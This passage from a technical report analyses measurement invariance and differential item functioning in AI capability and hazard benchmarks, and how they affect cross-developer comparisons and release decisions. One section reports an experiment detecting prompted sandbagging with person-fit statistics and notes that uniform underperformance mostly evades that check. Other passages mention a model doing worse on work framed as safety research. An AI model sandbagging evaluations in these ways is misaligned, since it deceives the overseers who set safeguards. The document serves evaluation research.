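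The way Epoch AI collects scores could create such shifts. Ho and colleagues note that external results generally do not use the same scaffold for every model. Epoch AI also keeps each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, which favours models tested in more settings. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate their models.

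Perfect scores cause a separate problem. The current method treats a score of 100% as 99.9%, or 6.9 logits, whereas a limit of 99% would give 4.6 logits. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. It could affect model families unequally if one has more perfect scores than another.

### Differences between developers on the index

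Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with the scores the index predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the developers optimise for different skills.

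Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar pattern using a factor-like analysis. The main dimension explained about half the variance in benchmark scores, and a second dimension separated agentic tasks from vision and mathematics. The five models at one end of the second dimension were all Claude models, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. But this dimension was only borderline significant, and the analysis filled in missing scores from similar models.

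Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also calculates separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates models' capabilities using only the benchmarks in one domain. If the benchmarks worked the same way for every developer's models, a developer's models should not score consistently higher in one domain than on the general index.

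Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most Claude generations scored higher on the software index than on the general one. They scored lower on mathematics than on the general index, although the gap was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

These comparisons are the closest the index comes to a DIF test between developers. They mean that Claude's position depends on the mix of benchmarks, since adding software benchmarks would tend to raise its score relative to other models even if no model had changed. This does not make the software benchmarks unfair, because software engineering is a real part of general capability. A fuller test would estimate the benchmarks' difficulties separately for each developer and compare the resulting links, which Epoch AI's published method does not do.

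### The cyber version of the index

The general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI adds 34 to build its Cyber ECI, which comes closer to measuring hazardous capability. An earlier version, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), used about 15 benchmarks, most of which tested how well models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The April version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

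Only some of these benchmarks help to place the two developers' models on a common scale. The scores for CVE-Bench, OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks and its simulated networks came from OpenAI's system cards. A benchmark run only on one developer's models can help rank those models, but it cannot link them to another developer's. The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore relies heavily on shared benchmarks, such as ExploitGym and the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

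Even shared benchmarks can be poor anchors if each developer runs them differently. For CyScenarioBench, Epoch AI took scores from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and confirmed with Irregular, which created the benchmark, that they were comparable. Epoch could not confirm further details of an internal benchmark from the security company XBOW, but included its results anyway.

Epoch AI scales its domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the four-month difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is about 5 points. By a rough calculation that gives the shared benchmarks equal influence, half of them would need to be 10 points easier for Anthropic's models for a linking error to explain that difference. That is 2.1 logits on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, or 0.8 on one with WeirdML's. Family differences in difficulty could therefore explain part of the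 gap, but they would have to be large and mostly in one direction to explain all of it.

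## Can these tests be trusted with few and closely related models?

Psychometricians designed DIF tests for exams that thousands of unrelated people take. A typical simulation, in *Microstate Response Model* (2026), has 4,096 students and 128 items, or 32 students per item. AI datasets often have more items than models. *Lost in Benchmarks?*, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, fits an IRT model to 12 AI models and 41,871 items, or about 3,500 items per model. Many AI models also descend from the same base model, so they are not independent test-takers.

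### How many models a DIF test needs

Adding items makes the estimate of each model's ability more precise but hardly improves the estimates of any single item's properties, as simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) show. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) found that, with $N$ models and $J$ items, errors in item properties shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ and errors in abilities in proportion to $1/\sqrt J$. Halving the error in an item's difficulty therefore takes four times as many models.

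If models pass a task about half the time, the estimated difference in its difficulty between two families of $n$ unrelated models each has a standard error of at least $\sqrt{8/n}$ logits. The table shows how many models each family needs for an 80% chance of detecting a shift.

| Size of the shift | One task, 5% threshold | 40 tasks, Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 logit | 63 | 132 |
| 0.64 logits (ETS's threshold for serious DIF) | 153 | 323 |

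Few developers have released that many models. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, only OpenAI (21 models) and Anthropic (11) had enough for the item-level tests. By the same calculation, a test with those numbers has an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the shift is about 2 logits or more, even at the looser 5% threshold.

The method of estimation matters as well. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three IRT models. Because they had generated the data, they could check the estimates against the true values. They compared four methods across 18,000 conditions:

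- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of ability, usually a normal one.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many sets of plausible parameter values.
- Variational inference fits a simpler approximation to the range of plausible values, which is faster.
- The pseudo-Siamese method, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, uses paired neural networks to estimate the properties of models and items.

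The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable methods could handle them, but sometimes gave unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions are common in AI data, where abilities may be skewed or clustered. DIF tests are especially vulnerable to these errors because they compare item properties between families, and each family has fewer models than the whole pool.

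Some of the instability comes from items that separate the models perfectly. If every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. This happens easily with few models, or when the abilities form two clusters with a gap between them.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect on refusal tests. They randomly split their models into two halves, fitted each separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. When the researchers added priors, which pull extreme estimates towards more typical values, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. Without priors, an analyst comparing two developers could easily mistake such a drop for non-uniform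 DIF.

### Running one model many times

Evaluators can run a model on the same task as many times as their budget allows, which is hardly possible with people. Repeated runs show how often that model passes, but not how other models in its family would do.

Suppose the models in a family differ in their chance of passing a task, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With $N$ models and $R$ runs of each, the standard error of the family's pass rate is

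$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{N}+\frac{0.16}{NR}}$$

The 0.16 is the average variance of a single run around the model's own pass rate.

| Data | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20 models, 1 run each | 11 points |
| 20 models, 100 runs each | 7 points |
| 200 models, 1 run each | 3.5 points |

Treating the 2,000 runs of 20 models as 2,000 separate models would give a standard error of about 1 point, six times too small. Rows for the same model with different scaffolds or prompts cause a similar problem.

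One solution is to keep one row per model and record how many of its runs passed, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) does. This can still overstate how precisely the analyst knows a task's difficulty. If a model fails a task 100 times because of one quirk, the usual formula treats the failures as 100 independent pieces of evidence that the task is hard.

On multiple-choice tests, the probability a model assigns to the correct option contains more information than a pass/fail result. Takayama and Shimizu simulated adding models to a set of 100 that had pass/fail results. Adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 with pass/fail results. The simulation assumed that both kinds of response had the same average and that the probabilities were less noisy.

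The assumption of equal averages may fail in practice. Takayama and Shimizu combined general-knowledge results from two public leaderboards, one with probabilities and one with pass/fail results. For the 22 models on both leaderboards, the pass/fail results tended to give higher ability estimates. Probabilities are unavailable for many closed models, so an analyst might use them for open families and pass/fail results for closed ones. The difference in format could then be mistaken for a difference between families.

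### Models that descend from one another

Public model collections contain many fine-tunes of a few base models, along with merges (models that combine the weights of others) and compressed copies. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication, because near-copies make estimates look more precise than they are and bias them towards the largest families. Takayama and Shimizu use data with 6,544 model entries but caution that this is not the number of independently developed families.

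DIF tests match models on ability, so it does little harm if related models are merely about equally capable. The difficulty arises when they also succeed and fail on the same tasks for reasons other than ability. If each base model has $m$ descendants in the data, and their results on a task correlate at $r$ after matching, the variance of the family's pass rate is larger than for unrelated models by a factor of

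$$1+(m-1)r$$

Suppose two developers each have 20 models, made up of five fine-tunes of each of four base models, and $r$ is 0.5. The factor is 3, so each developer's 20 models provide about as much information as seven unrelated ones. A test with a nominal 5% threshold would flag about 26% of tasks even if the developers' training methods did not differ systematically. On a 40-task suite, that is about ten false flags instead of two.

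Whether these flags are false depends on what evaluators want to know. If they only want to compare these 40 models, a quirk that five of them share is a real difference that affects their scores. If they want to know how a developer's training affects performance on a task, including for its next base model, they have only four observations per developer.

More fine-tunes of the same base models would not help with the broader question. Suppose each task's difficulty varies randomly across base models with a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, and the developers do not otherwise differ. The developers' averages would then differ by more than 0.64 logits on about a quarter of the tasks with four base models each, but on only about 2% with 16 each. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) derives a similar limit for numerical estimates pooled from several language models. Sampling each model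 more times cannot reduce the uncertainty below the level created by differences between the models.

Hardy and colleagues handle pseudo-replication by giving each contributor, usually the account that submitted the models, a random effect on ability. Contributors account for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for architecture and 2% for the type of tuning and format. After adjustment for contributor, size and tuning, about 90% of the models in the top tenth of the ranking stayed there, but the very top changed almost completely.

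This correction is incomplete for DIF because the contributor effect changes only a model's abilities, so it does not capture quirks that related models share on particular items. The correction also treats two fine-tunes of the same Llama model as unrelated if different accounts submitted them.

Takayama and Shimizu's data may contain an example of a shared quirk. On questions about government and politics, models derived from Mistral formed a separate branch in a plot of estimated ability against average probability of a correct answer. The branches nearly merged when the researchers weighted the average toward highly discriminating questions. But the method of estimating ability forces this weighted average to agree closely with the ability estimate, so the merging is not evidence that the family difference had disappeared.

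### Uninformative tasks, short suites and missing results

An item that every model passes or every model fails gives no information about differences between them, and its difficulty has no finite estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore removed such items, along with unanswered ones, which reduced their collection from 5,255 items to 5,067. On hazard tests the loss can be much larger. In Meta's comparison of four models on CyBench, the totals for each difficulty band imply that at least 18 of the 40 tasks were solved by none of the models. Those tasks could still favour one family once models can solve some of them.

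A large pool of models does not guarantee informative items either. With more than 6,500 model entries, Takayama and Shimizu estimated a discrimination of zero for 46 of 100 abstract algebra questions and 58 of 100 college mathematics questions, but only 5 of 193 government and politics questions. The chance of answering a zero-discrimination question correctly does not rise with estimated ability, so its difficulty cannot be meaningfully compared between families.

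Some item statistics fail even when an item still provides some information. A common measure of how two pass/fail items are related becomes unstable if one of the four combinations of results never occurs, such as when no model passes the harder item and fails the easier one. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists this as a known weakness of methods for finding faulty items.

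Agentic suites are short because each task is long and expensive to build and run. CyBench has 40 tasks, Terminal-Bench has 89 and AppWorld has 24, according to *Data*, the textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab. Even if all 40 CyBench tasks were perfectly matched to a model's ability, the standard error of its ability estimate would be about 0.32 logits, rising to 0.43 if only 22 of them were informative. A short suite also leaves few candidates for anchor items, and removing several suspect tasks could change what the suite measures.

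Many analyses are impossible because developers publish only total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the results on each item, partly so that analysts can detect items that reward something other than the intended capability. A pass/fail table with anonymous task labels would be enough for most DIF tests and would not reveal the tasks.

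Item results would still not show which closed models share a base model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that missing information about how developers build and deploy models threatens the conclusions researchers can draw from them. The responses may help to find duplicates, though finding different models with a common ancestor would be harder. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried 16 model services again on 500 items and compared the answers with earlier ones. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and could not tell apart two listings that seemed to be the same model.

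### Random effects and better cut-offs

A hierarchical model can represent both the developer and the base model:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta_i-b_j+u_{jd}+v_{jl}$$

Here $u_{jd}$ is how much easier task $j$ is for developer $d$'s models in general, and $v_{jl}$ is the further shift for base model $l$ and its descendants. The analyst treats both as random draws and estimates how much they vary. Separating them requires several base models from at least some developers. If each developer has only one, $u$ and $v$ always occur together, so the analyst cannot tell their effects apart.

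Linguists have a similar problem because languages in the same family resemble one another. In *Computational Typology* (2025), a statistical model of two grammatical features fit the data far better once it included language families. But its estimate of the correlation between the features within families was 0.50, with a 95% interval from −0.67 to 0.98. Accounting for family relationships can therefore reveal how little evidence the data provide on a question.

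Hierarchical models also pull uncertain estimates towards zero. Suppose a task seems one logit harder for a family, with a standard error of 0.7 logits, and true shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The hierarchical estimate is then only 0.34 logits. This shrinkage prevents many false alarms, but it would hide most of a real one-logit shift in a small family. Evaluators should therefore look at each estimate's interval as well as the estimate itself.

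Uncertainty intervals can be too narrow. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a pilot study of how a prompt's framing affects refusals, a random-effects model gave a narrower interval than a method that made fewer assumptions about how items vary. The paper attributes this partly to the model's stronger assumptions and partly to a fast approximation that understates uncertainty in small samples.

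The HarmBench audit set its threshold by simulating matrices without DIF. A threshold set this way will be too low if the simulation treats related models as independent. Analysts could add quirks that related models share to the simulation, but they would have to estimate how strong those quirks are.

Another option is to shuffle the developer labels among base models, keeping each base model's descendants together, and recalculate the DIF statistics each time. With four base models from each of two developers, there are 70 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the developers' names does not change a two-sided statistic, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.03. With three base models each, it is 2/20, or 0.10, so no result could be significant at the 5% level. The number of independent base models therefore limits the evidence, even if the response matrix has hundreds of rows.

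### Changing one training factor at a time

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. For example, researchers could train two copies of one base model that differ only in refusal training, then give both the same cyber tasks. Any systematic difference in their results would come from the refusal training or from chance variation between training runs.

Repeated runs are useful here because the question is about two particular models. Suppose one model passes a task 50% of the time and the other 38%, a gap of 12 points, or half a logit. With 100 runs of each, the standard error of the gap is 7 points, so chance could explain it. With 400 runs of each, the standard error is 3.5 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Testing all 40 tasks in a suite this way would take 32,000 runs, which is practical for multiple-choice questions but expensive for agents.

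Such an experiment can also reveal a shift that affects every task equally, which DIF methods would count as lower ability. If training on refusals alone lowered performance on every cyber task, reduced willingness would be a more natural explanation than lost skill. Researchers could test this by rewording the same tasks so they don't sound dangerous and checking whether the drop disappears.

The closest experiment is *TokSuite*, whose 14 models differed only in their tokenizers. It measured accuracy on general questions, and because it had only one model per tokenizer, it cannot fully separate a tokenizer's effect on an item from random variation between training runs. No published experiment of this kind seems to test for DIF on a hazardous-capability suite. Such an experiment would need several training runs for each condition and more than one base model. Even then, results from small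 models might not apply to leading ones, and showing that a factor can cause DIF would not show that it explains a difference between two existing families.

### Checking one model's answers

Person-fit statistics need only one model from a family, provided that other models have supplied the item properties. They measure whether the model's pattern of passes and failures is plausible for its estimated ability. With $x_j$ as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $P_j$ as the expected chance of passing, the log-likelihood of the pattern is

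$$\ell=\sum_j\left[x_j\ln P_j+(1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\right]$$

The statistic $l_z$ standardizes $\ell$ by subtracting its expected value at that ability and dividing by its standard deviation. A strongly negative $l_z$ means the pattern is unusual.

Suppose a suite has 20 easy tasks, which a model should pass 88% of the time, and 20 hard tasks, which it should pass 12% of the time. A model that passes 18 easy tasks and 2 hard ones has an $l_z$ of 0.4. A model that passes 15 easy tasks and 5 hard ones also passes 20 in total, so it has the same estimated ability under the Rasch model, but its $l_z$ is −2.5.

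Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether this could detect sandbagging, in which a model changes its behaviour because it is being evaluated. They told models in system prompts to be as cautious as possible on 196 HarmBench items, so the results concern refusal behaviour. The cut-off flagged 10% of normal models.

| Where the model became more cautious | Share of runs that person-fit flagged |
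|---|---|
| Only on prompts with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Only in the model's weakest category of harm | 90% |
| On every item | 35% |

Person-fit works poorly when a model changes its behaviour on every item, because its responses look like those of an ordinary model with a different ability. The uniform prompts raised models' estimated tendency to refuse by a median of 1.69 logits, while the selective ones raised it by 0.24 to 0.35. On a hazard test, a model that underperformed evenly across all tasks would look like a less capable one.

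Comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate closes much of this gap. On a 40-item test, this comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Using both checks flagged 94–97% of the runs in all three conditions, though a normal model then has two chances of being flagged by mistake. The comparison requires a trustworthy earlier result, which a new model does not have, and it would miss a model that had underperformed from the start. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that models trained to deceive might be harder to catch than models following a prompt.

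An unusual pattern could come from sandbagging, but it could also come from leaked items, a tokenizer problem or DIF that affects the model's whole family. If a check at the 10% cut-off flagged half of one developer's models and few of anyone else's, DIF would be a plausible explanation, and evaluators could examine which items caused the flags.

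## When does a safety decision need invariance, and what can be done when it fails?

How much invariance a safety decision requires depends on what the decision compares. A developer can show that its model can write a working exploit without an invariant test, but it needs one to show that its model is no better at exploitation than a competitor's. How serious an error is depends on whether it hides a danger or exaggerates it.

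### Three decisions

| Decision | Invariance needed | What else the evidence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can this model do a named dangerous task? | None | A realistic task, a good set-up and enough attempts |
| Is it more capable than another developer's model? | Scalar to compare developers' averages, strict to compare two particular models | A gap larger than the likely bias and sampling error |
| Have both models crossed one threshold on a shared scale? | Strict, with sound anchors if the models took different tests | Estimates well clear of the threshold |

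Testing whether a model can do a named task doesn't require invariance, because it involves one model and no comparison between groups. Zhicheng Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* also treats invariance as not applicable to single-model studies. One success shows that the model can do the task, but failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails ten times, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper limit). A model with a 5% chance would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time, yet an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

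Invariance matters once the evaluator treats a task result as evidence of something broader. Passing a capture-the-flag task could reflect exploitation skill in one model family and a memorised solution in another.

We can report that one model passed 26 of 40 tasks and another passed 22 without assuming invariance. But the claim that the first is better at exploiting vulnerabilities requires the tasks to work the same way, or nearly the same way, for both models. If DIF could shift the comparison by 0.3 logits, it could reverse a lead of 0.2 logits but not a lead of 2.

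Whether DIF can change a threshold decision depends on how far each model is from the threshold, not on the gap between models. Suppose the threshold is 3.0 logits, and the evaluator estimates model A at 4.5 and model B at 2.8. If DIF has lowered B's estimate by 0.3, B's true ability is 3.1. The ranking is still right, but the evaluator has missed a model that needs safeguards.

### Release decisions based on comparisons with existing models

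Meta and Reflection AI each compared a new model with existing open models to judge how much risk releasing it would add, given what attackers can already get. Meta concluded that its Code World Model generally performed at or below the level of three such models, including its own Llama 4 Maverick, and released it. Reflection AI rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. A model gets this rating if it does not materially expand the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose.

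In these comparisons, a problem that lowers only the new model's score can hide added risk, and so can one that raises only the older models' scores. The opposite errors make a release look more dangerous than it is. For example, gpt-oss-120b's soft refusals on CyBench may have lowered the level that the Code World Model had to stay below, which would make the comparison more cautious. The Code World Model's malformed answers, however, could have hidden risk if Meta had not recovered its choices before scoring.

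Some of Meta's other choices also erred on the side of caution by favouring the new model. Meta tried several system prompts with the Code World Model on biology questions. On a test of DNA and protein sequences, it let the Code World Model call tools in the format recommended for that model, while the other models used a shared format. Meta also ran ordinary capability benchmarks on the three comparison models to check that its set-up had not weakened them.

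An undetected handicap could still change the result on some tests. The last column below gives the smallest handicap that would hide a score equal to the best comparison model's.

| Test | Code World Model | Best comparison model | Handicap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | 25.0% | 27.5% | 0.1 logits |
| BioProtocol | 43.6% | 51.0% | 0.3 logits |
| WMDP cybersecurity questions | 63.6% | 70.5% | 0.3 logits |
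| BioLP-Bench | 17.7% | 25.0% | 0.4 logits |
| WMDP biology questions | 78.1% | 86.4% | 0.6 logits |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 23.8% | 40.7% | 0.8 logits |

In OpenAI's experiment, describing coding tasks as safety research lowered GPT-6 Astra's performance by roughly half a logit. If the Code World Model alone had been handicapped by that much, correcting for it would reverse the first four comparisons but not the last two. Meta's conclusion might hold even then, because a model slightly better than one that attackers already have adds little risk.

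Meta did not fine-tune the models to remove their refusals, because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for open-weight models, since one expert can publish a modified version for everyone else. Meta itself cites a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov on removing Llama 3's safety training in minutes. Removing refusals would probably help gpt-oss-120b most, which would leave the Code World Model further behind.

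Beam's position among the 13 models that Reflection AI tested depends heavily on the test and the scoring rule.

| Biology test | Beam's score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 1st |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | Joint 3rd |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 8th |
| DNA fragment design, average attempt | 82.1% | 11th |
| DNA fragment design, solved at least once in three attempts | 100% | Joint 1st, with ten others |
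| Evading DNA screening, average attempt | 27.9% | 11th |
| Evading DNA screening, best of three attempts | 51.6% | 5th |

Beam and nearly all the other models can design DNA fragments, and that matters more for added risk than Beam's rank of 11th on an average attempt. If an attacker can tell which attempt worked, the best of three attempts is more relevant than the average. Beam's first place on human pathogens is also less alarming than it looks, because the top five models are within one percentage point of each other.

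The cyber results are harder to interpret. Most models solved all or nearly all of Irregular's 14 easy tasks. Beam solved only nine, but it solved the second-highest number of hard tasks. If all the tasks measured one ability in the same way for every model, a model that did this well on the hard tasks should rarely fail the easy ones. Refusals, a missing skill, chance or the test software could explain the pattern. Reflection AI used its own agent software, Mirror, and cautions that scores depend on such software as much as on the model. If something held Beam back on the easy tasks, it may have done so on harder ones too, and Beam's total would understate what it can do.

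Totals also can't show whether a new model can do something that no existing model can. Suppose three existing models each solve 10 of 40 tasks, and together they solve 18 different ones. A new model that also solves 10 adds a capability only if some of its 10 are outside those 18. Comparing the lists of solved tasks shows this without a common scale. The evaluator should then rerun the existing models on any tasks outside the 18 that the new model solved, in case they failed by chance.

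The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses this kind of comparison. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute) says a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets several conditions, including scoring no higher than an accepted reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability. The developer then does not need independent external evaluators. A handicap that lowers only the new model's scores could therefore exempt it from the external evaluation that might have found the handicap.

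Under the code, developers must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error. That margin should cover family differences as well as sampling error. Suppose the estimated gap between two models has a standard error of 0.3 logits, and unknown family differences add independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits. The combined uncertainty is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$ logits. To be 95% confident that the new model is no more capable, the developer would need it to score about 0.8 logits lower, compared with 0.5 for sampling error alone.

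### Does invariance have to come first?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) take the strictest view in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They regard invariance as necessary for comparing measurements between populations, and argue that researchers cannot take it for granted even between language models. Their example is MMLU, which has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. In a simple average, an improvement in law counts almost six times as much as an equal improvement in chemistry, so fine-tuning a model on law could seem to raise its general intelligence. WMDP is similarly unbalanced, with nearly five times as many questions on cybersecurity as on chemistry.

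Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can still rank models usefully, but note that rankings are stable across related tests only when the models are trained on the same data, and models from different developers are not.

Nobody can yet prove invariance for hazardous-capability suites, because few developers have enough independent models. If evaluators required proof, they would have to make release decisions without any comparison between developers.

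In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart and colleagues argue for a different condition, that a score should be shown to measure one attribute before anyone uses it to compare models. An overall score may still rank models' overall safety well enough for some purposes, but it can't show that one model is safer in a particular respect. Their evidence concerns refusals. If the same condition were applied to a cyber suite, the total score could still support a broad ranking, but a claim about exploitation would need a score from exploitation tasks alone.

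This condition is easier to check because an analyst can pool every developer's models to look for separate factors. But a suite that meets the condition can still contain tasks that are harder for one family than for others.

A more practical argument is that if a model has done something dangerous, it does not matter why it succeeded. Defenders need to respond to an agent that breaks into a realistic network, whether it used general skill or remembered one article from its training data. Similarly, one reason Meta gives for allowing ten attempts at each cyber task is that real attackers get several tries.

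This argument is convincing when a demonstration succeeds, but a failed demonstration may only reflect a refusal or a poor set-up. Evaluators also can't safely demonstrate the most dangerous biological tasks, so they rely on questions and harmless substitutes. How well those substitutes predict performance on the real task may differ between model families.

Reflection AI came closer to a direct test with a small trial. It gave 20 people with no scientific training five hours to plan, without laboratory work, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi. However, nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, Kimi's average would have been 1.1. The trial avoids the problem of comparing models'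 answers to test questions, but 20 people are too few to show that the two models are equally safe.

Reassuring claims should therefore need more evidence of invariance than alarming ones. A single realistic success can justify safeguards, but a developer who argues that a new model is no more dangerous than existing ones should show either that the tasks work similarly for all of them or that any plausible differences are too small to change the conclusion.

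### Would the cause still affect someone misusing the model?

As a general rule, *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) recommends keeping an item that shows DIF if the second attribute it draws on fits the construct, and removing it if not.

For a hazard test, the evaluator can apply this rule by asking whether the cause of the DIF would still affect someone misusing the model. If it would, that cause is part of how dangerous the model is, but if an attacker could easily get around it, the score should not depend on it.

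| Cause of DIF | Would it still affect someone misusing the model? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | No, because a person can read an answer with a stray symbol in it | Repair the scoring and rescore every model |
| Leaked items | Usually not, because a memorised solution rarely works on a new target | Use private or rewritten tasks, but keep items whose memorised content is itself dangerous |
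| Refusals | It depends on whether attackers can get around them | Measure capability without refusals and report refusals separately |
| Real domain knowledge | Yes | Keep the items and report the skill |
| Test set-up | Only if attackers would face the same limits | Give each model tools and prompts at least as good as an attacker's |

Deciding how to treat leaked items takes some judgement, because only some memorised answers are useful to an attacker. Remembering the hidden string from an old hacking competition doesn't help a model assist an attack on a hospital, but a model that remembers a hazardous fact from a WMDP question can pass it on to an attacker, however it learned it.

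Whether refusals are a real obstacle to misuse depends on who has access to the model's weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users and block accounts, so refusals may remain an obstacle there, but someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The EU code provides for evaluators to have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, which separates the model's capabilities from its refusals.

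The attacker's skill and resources also matter. A novice may be unable to build a good scaffold, while a well-funded group could improve on the evaluator's. The EU code requires developers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the scenario they are assessing. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and other methods that bring out a model's best performance. A developer that considers only novices should also ask whether a skilled person could build a scaffold and share it.

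This test works only if the evaluator knows the cause of the DIF, which cannot be learned from the statistics alone. OpenAI, for example, did not find the exact cause of GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research. If the cause is unknown, the cautious choice is to assume that an attacker could remove the handicap.

### What each remedy costs

Suppose a suite has 40 tasks, eight of which involve reverse engineering. All 40 are equally difficult for a model from family A, which passes half of them. A model from family B does equally well on the other 32 tasks, but the reverse engineering tasks are one logit harder for B's models, so it passes only 27% of those eight. The expected totals are 20 for A and about 18 for B.

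If a scoring error caused the difference, the evaluator should fix the error. Reflection AI applied the same fix to every model by removing the stray dollar sign from its answers. Fixes take staff time and can introduce new errors. For instance, a language model that extracts answers might choose an option when the tested model had not settled on one.

Dropping the eight tasks gives both models 50%. That is the right result if the difference comes from a fault the evaluator can't repair. But if A's models really are better at reverse engineering, dropping the tasks hides a hazardous skill. This could happen often, because developers filter dangerous material from their training data to different degrees. The tasks that depend on this material may show the most DIF because one family is more dangerous on them. Dropping the eight tasks also shortens the test, which increases the sampling error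 of the total by about 12%.

Under partial invariance, the evaluator keeps all the tasks but estimates a separate difficulty for family B on the eight affected ones. Those eight tasks still help to rank B's models against each other, but they no longer affect the comparison of B's average ability with A's. Both models in the example would therefore get the same ability estimate, just as if the evaluator had dropped the tasks. Anyone who sees only that estimate would again miss A's advantage in reverse engineering, so the evaluator should publish the separate difficulties too.

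*A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) says that partial invariance is likely in practice, but that methods for finding which parameters differ can be clunky. With many families, the analyst must also decide which families need their own item difficulty. *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021) flags an item for a group if the item shows DIF against more than half of the other groups.

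These methods need more models than most developers have. With 11 models, the standard error of one task's difficulty is at least 0.6 logits, and poorly chosen anchors add further error. Stewart and colleagues chose simpler DIF tests partly because they doubted that 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models were enough for separate item estimates and anchor selection.

Reporting separate scores would show that A and B are equal on the 32 other tasks and that A is better at reverse engineering. This is usually more informative than one adjusted total, but a score from eight tasks is imprecise. At a pass rate of 50%, its standard error is about 18 percentage points, compared with 8 for all 40 tasks. Having several scores also makes thresholds harder to apply. If a developer must add safeguards whenever any of five independent scores crosses a threshold, and each has a 5% chance of crossing it by mistake,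 the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Separate scores can also absorb real differences between developers, as they may have done in the HarmBench audit.

When a prompt or scaffold suits only some model families, better elicitation for each model addresses the cause of the problem. It is expensive, and developers usually know their own models best. Putting extra effort into the new model is the cautious choice in a release decision, but a developer that wants to release a model has little incentive to make it look more dangerous. An outside evaluator could give every model the same budget for improving its set-up, rather than the same set-up.

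Choosing the best of several prompts also inflates scores. If six prompts are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.5 points above the true rate on average. Choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another avoids this.

Finally, evaluators can publish results with and without the suspect tasks. Reflection AI did something similar when it reported Beam's accuracy on World-Class Biology both with and without refusals. Publishing both results takes little extra work and shows whether including the suspect tasks changes the conclusion. But different DIF methods can flag different tasks, so a developer could try several and emphasise the most convenient result.

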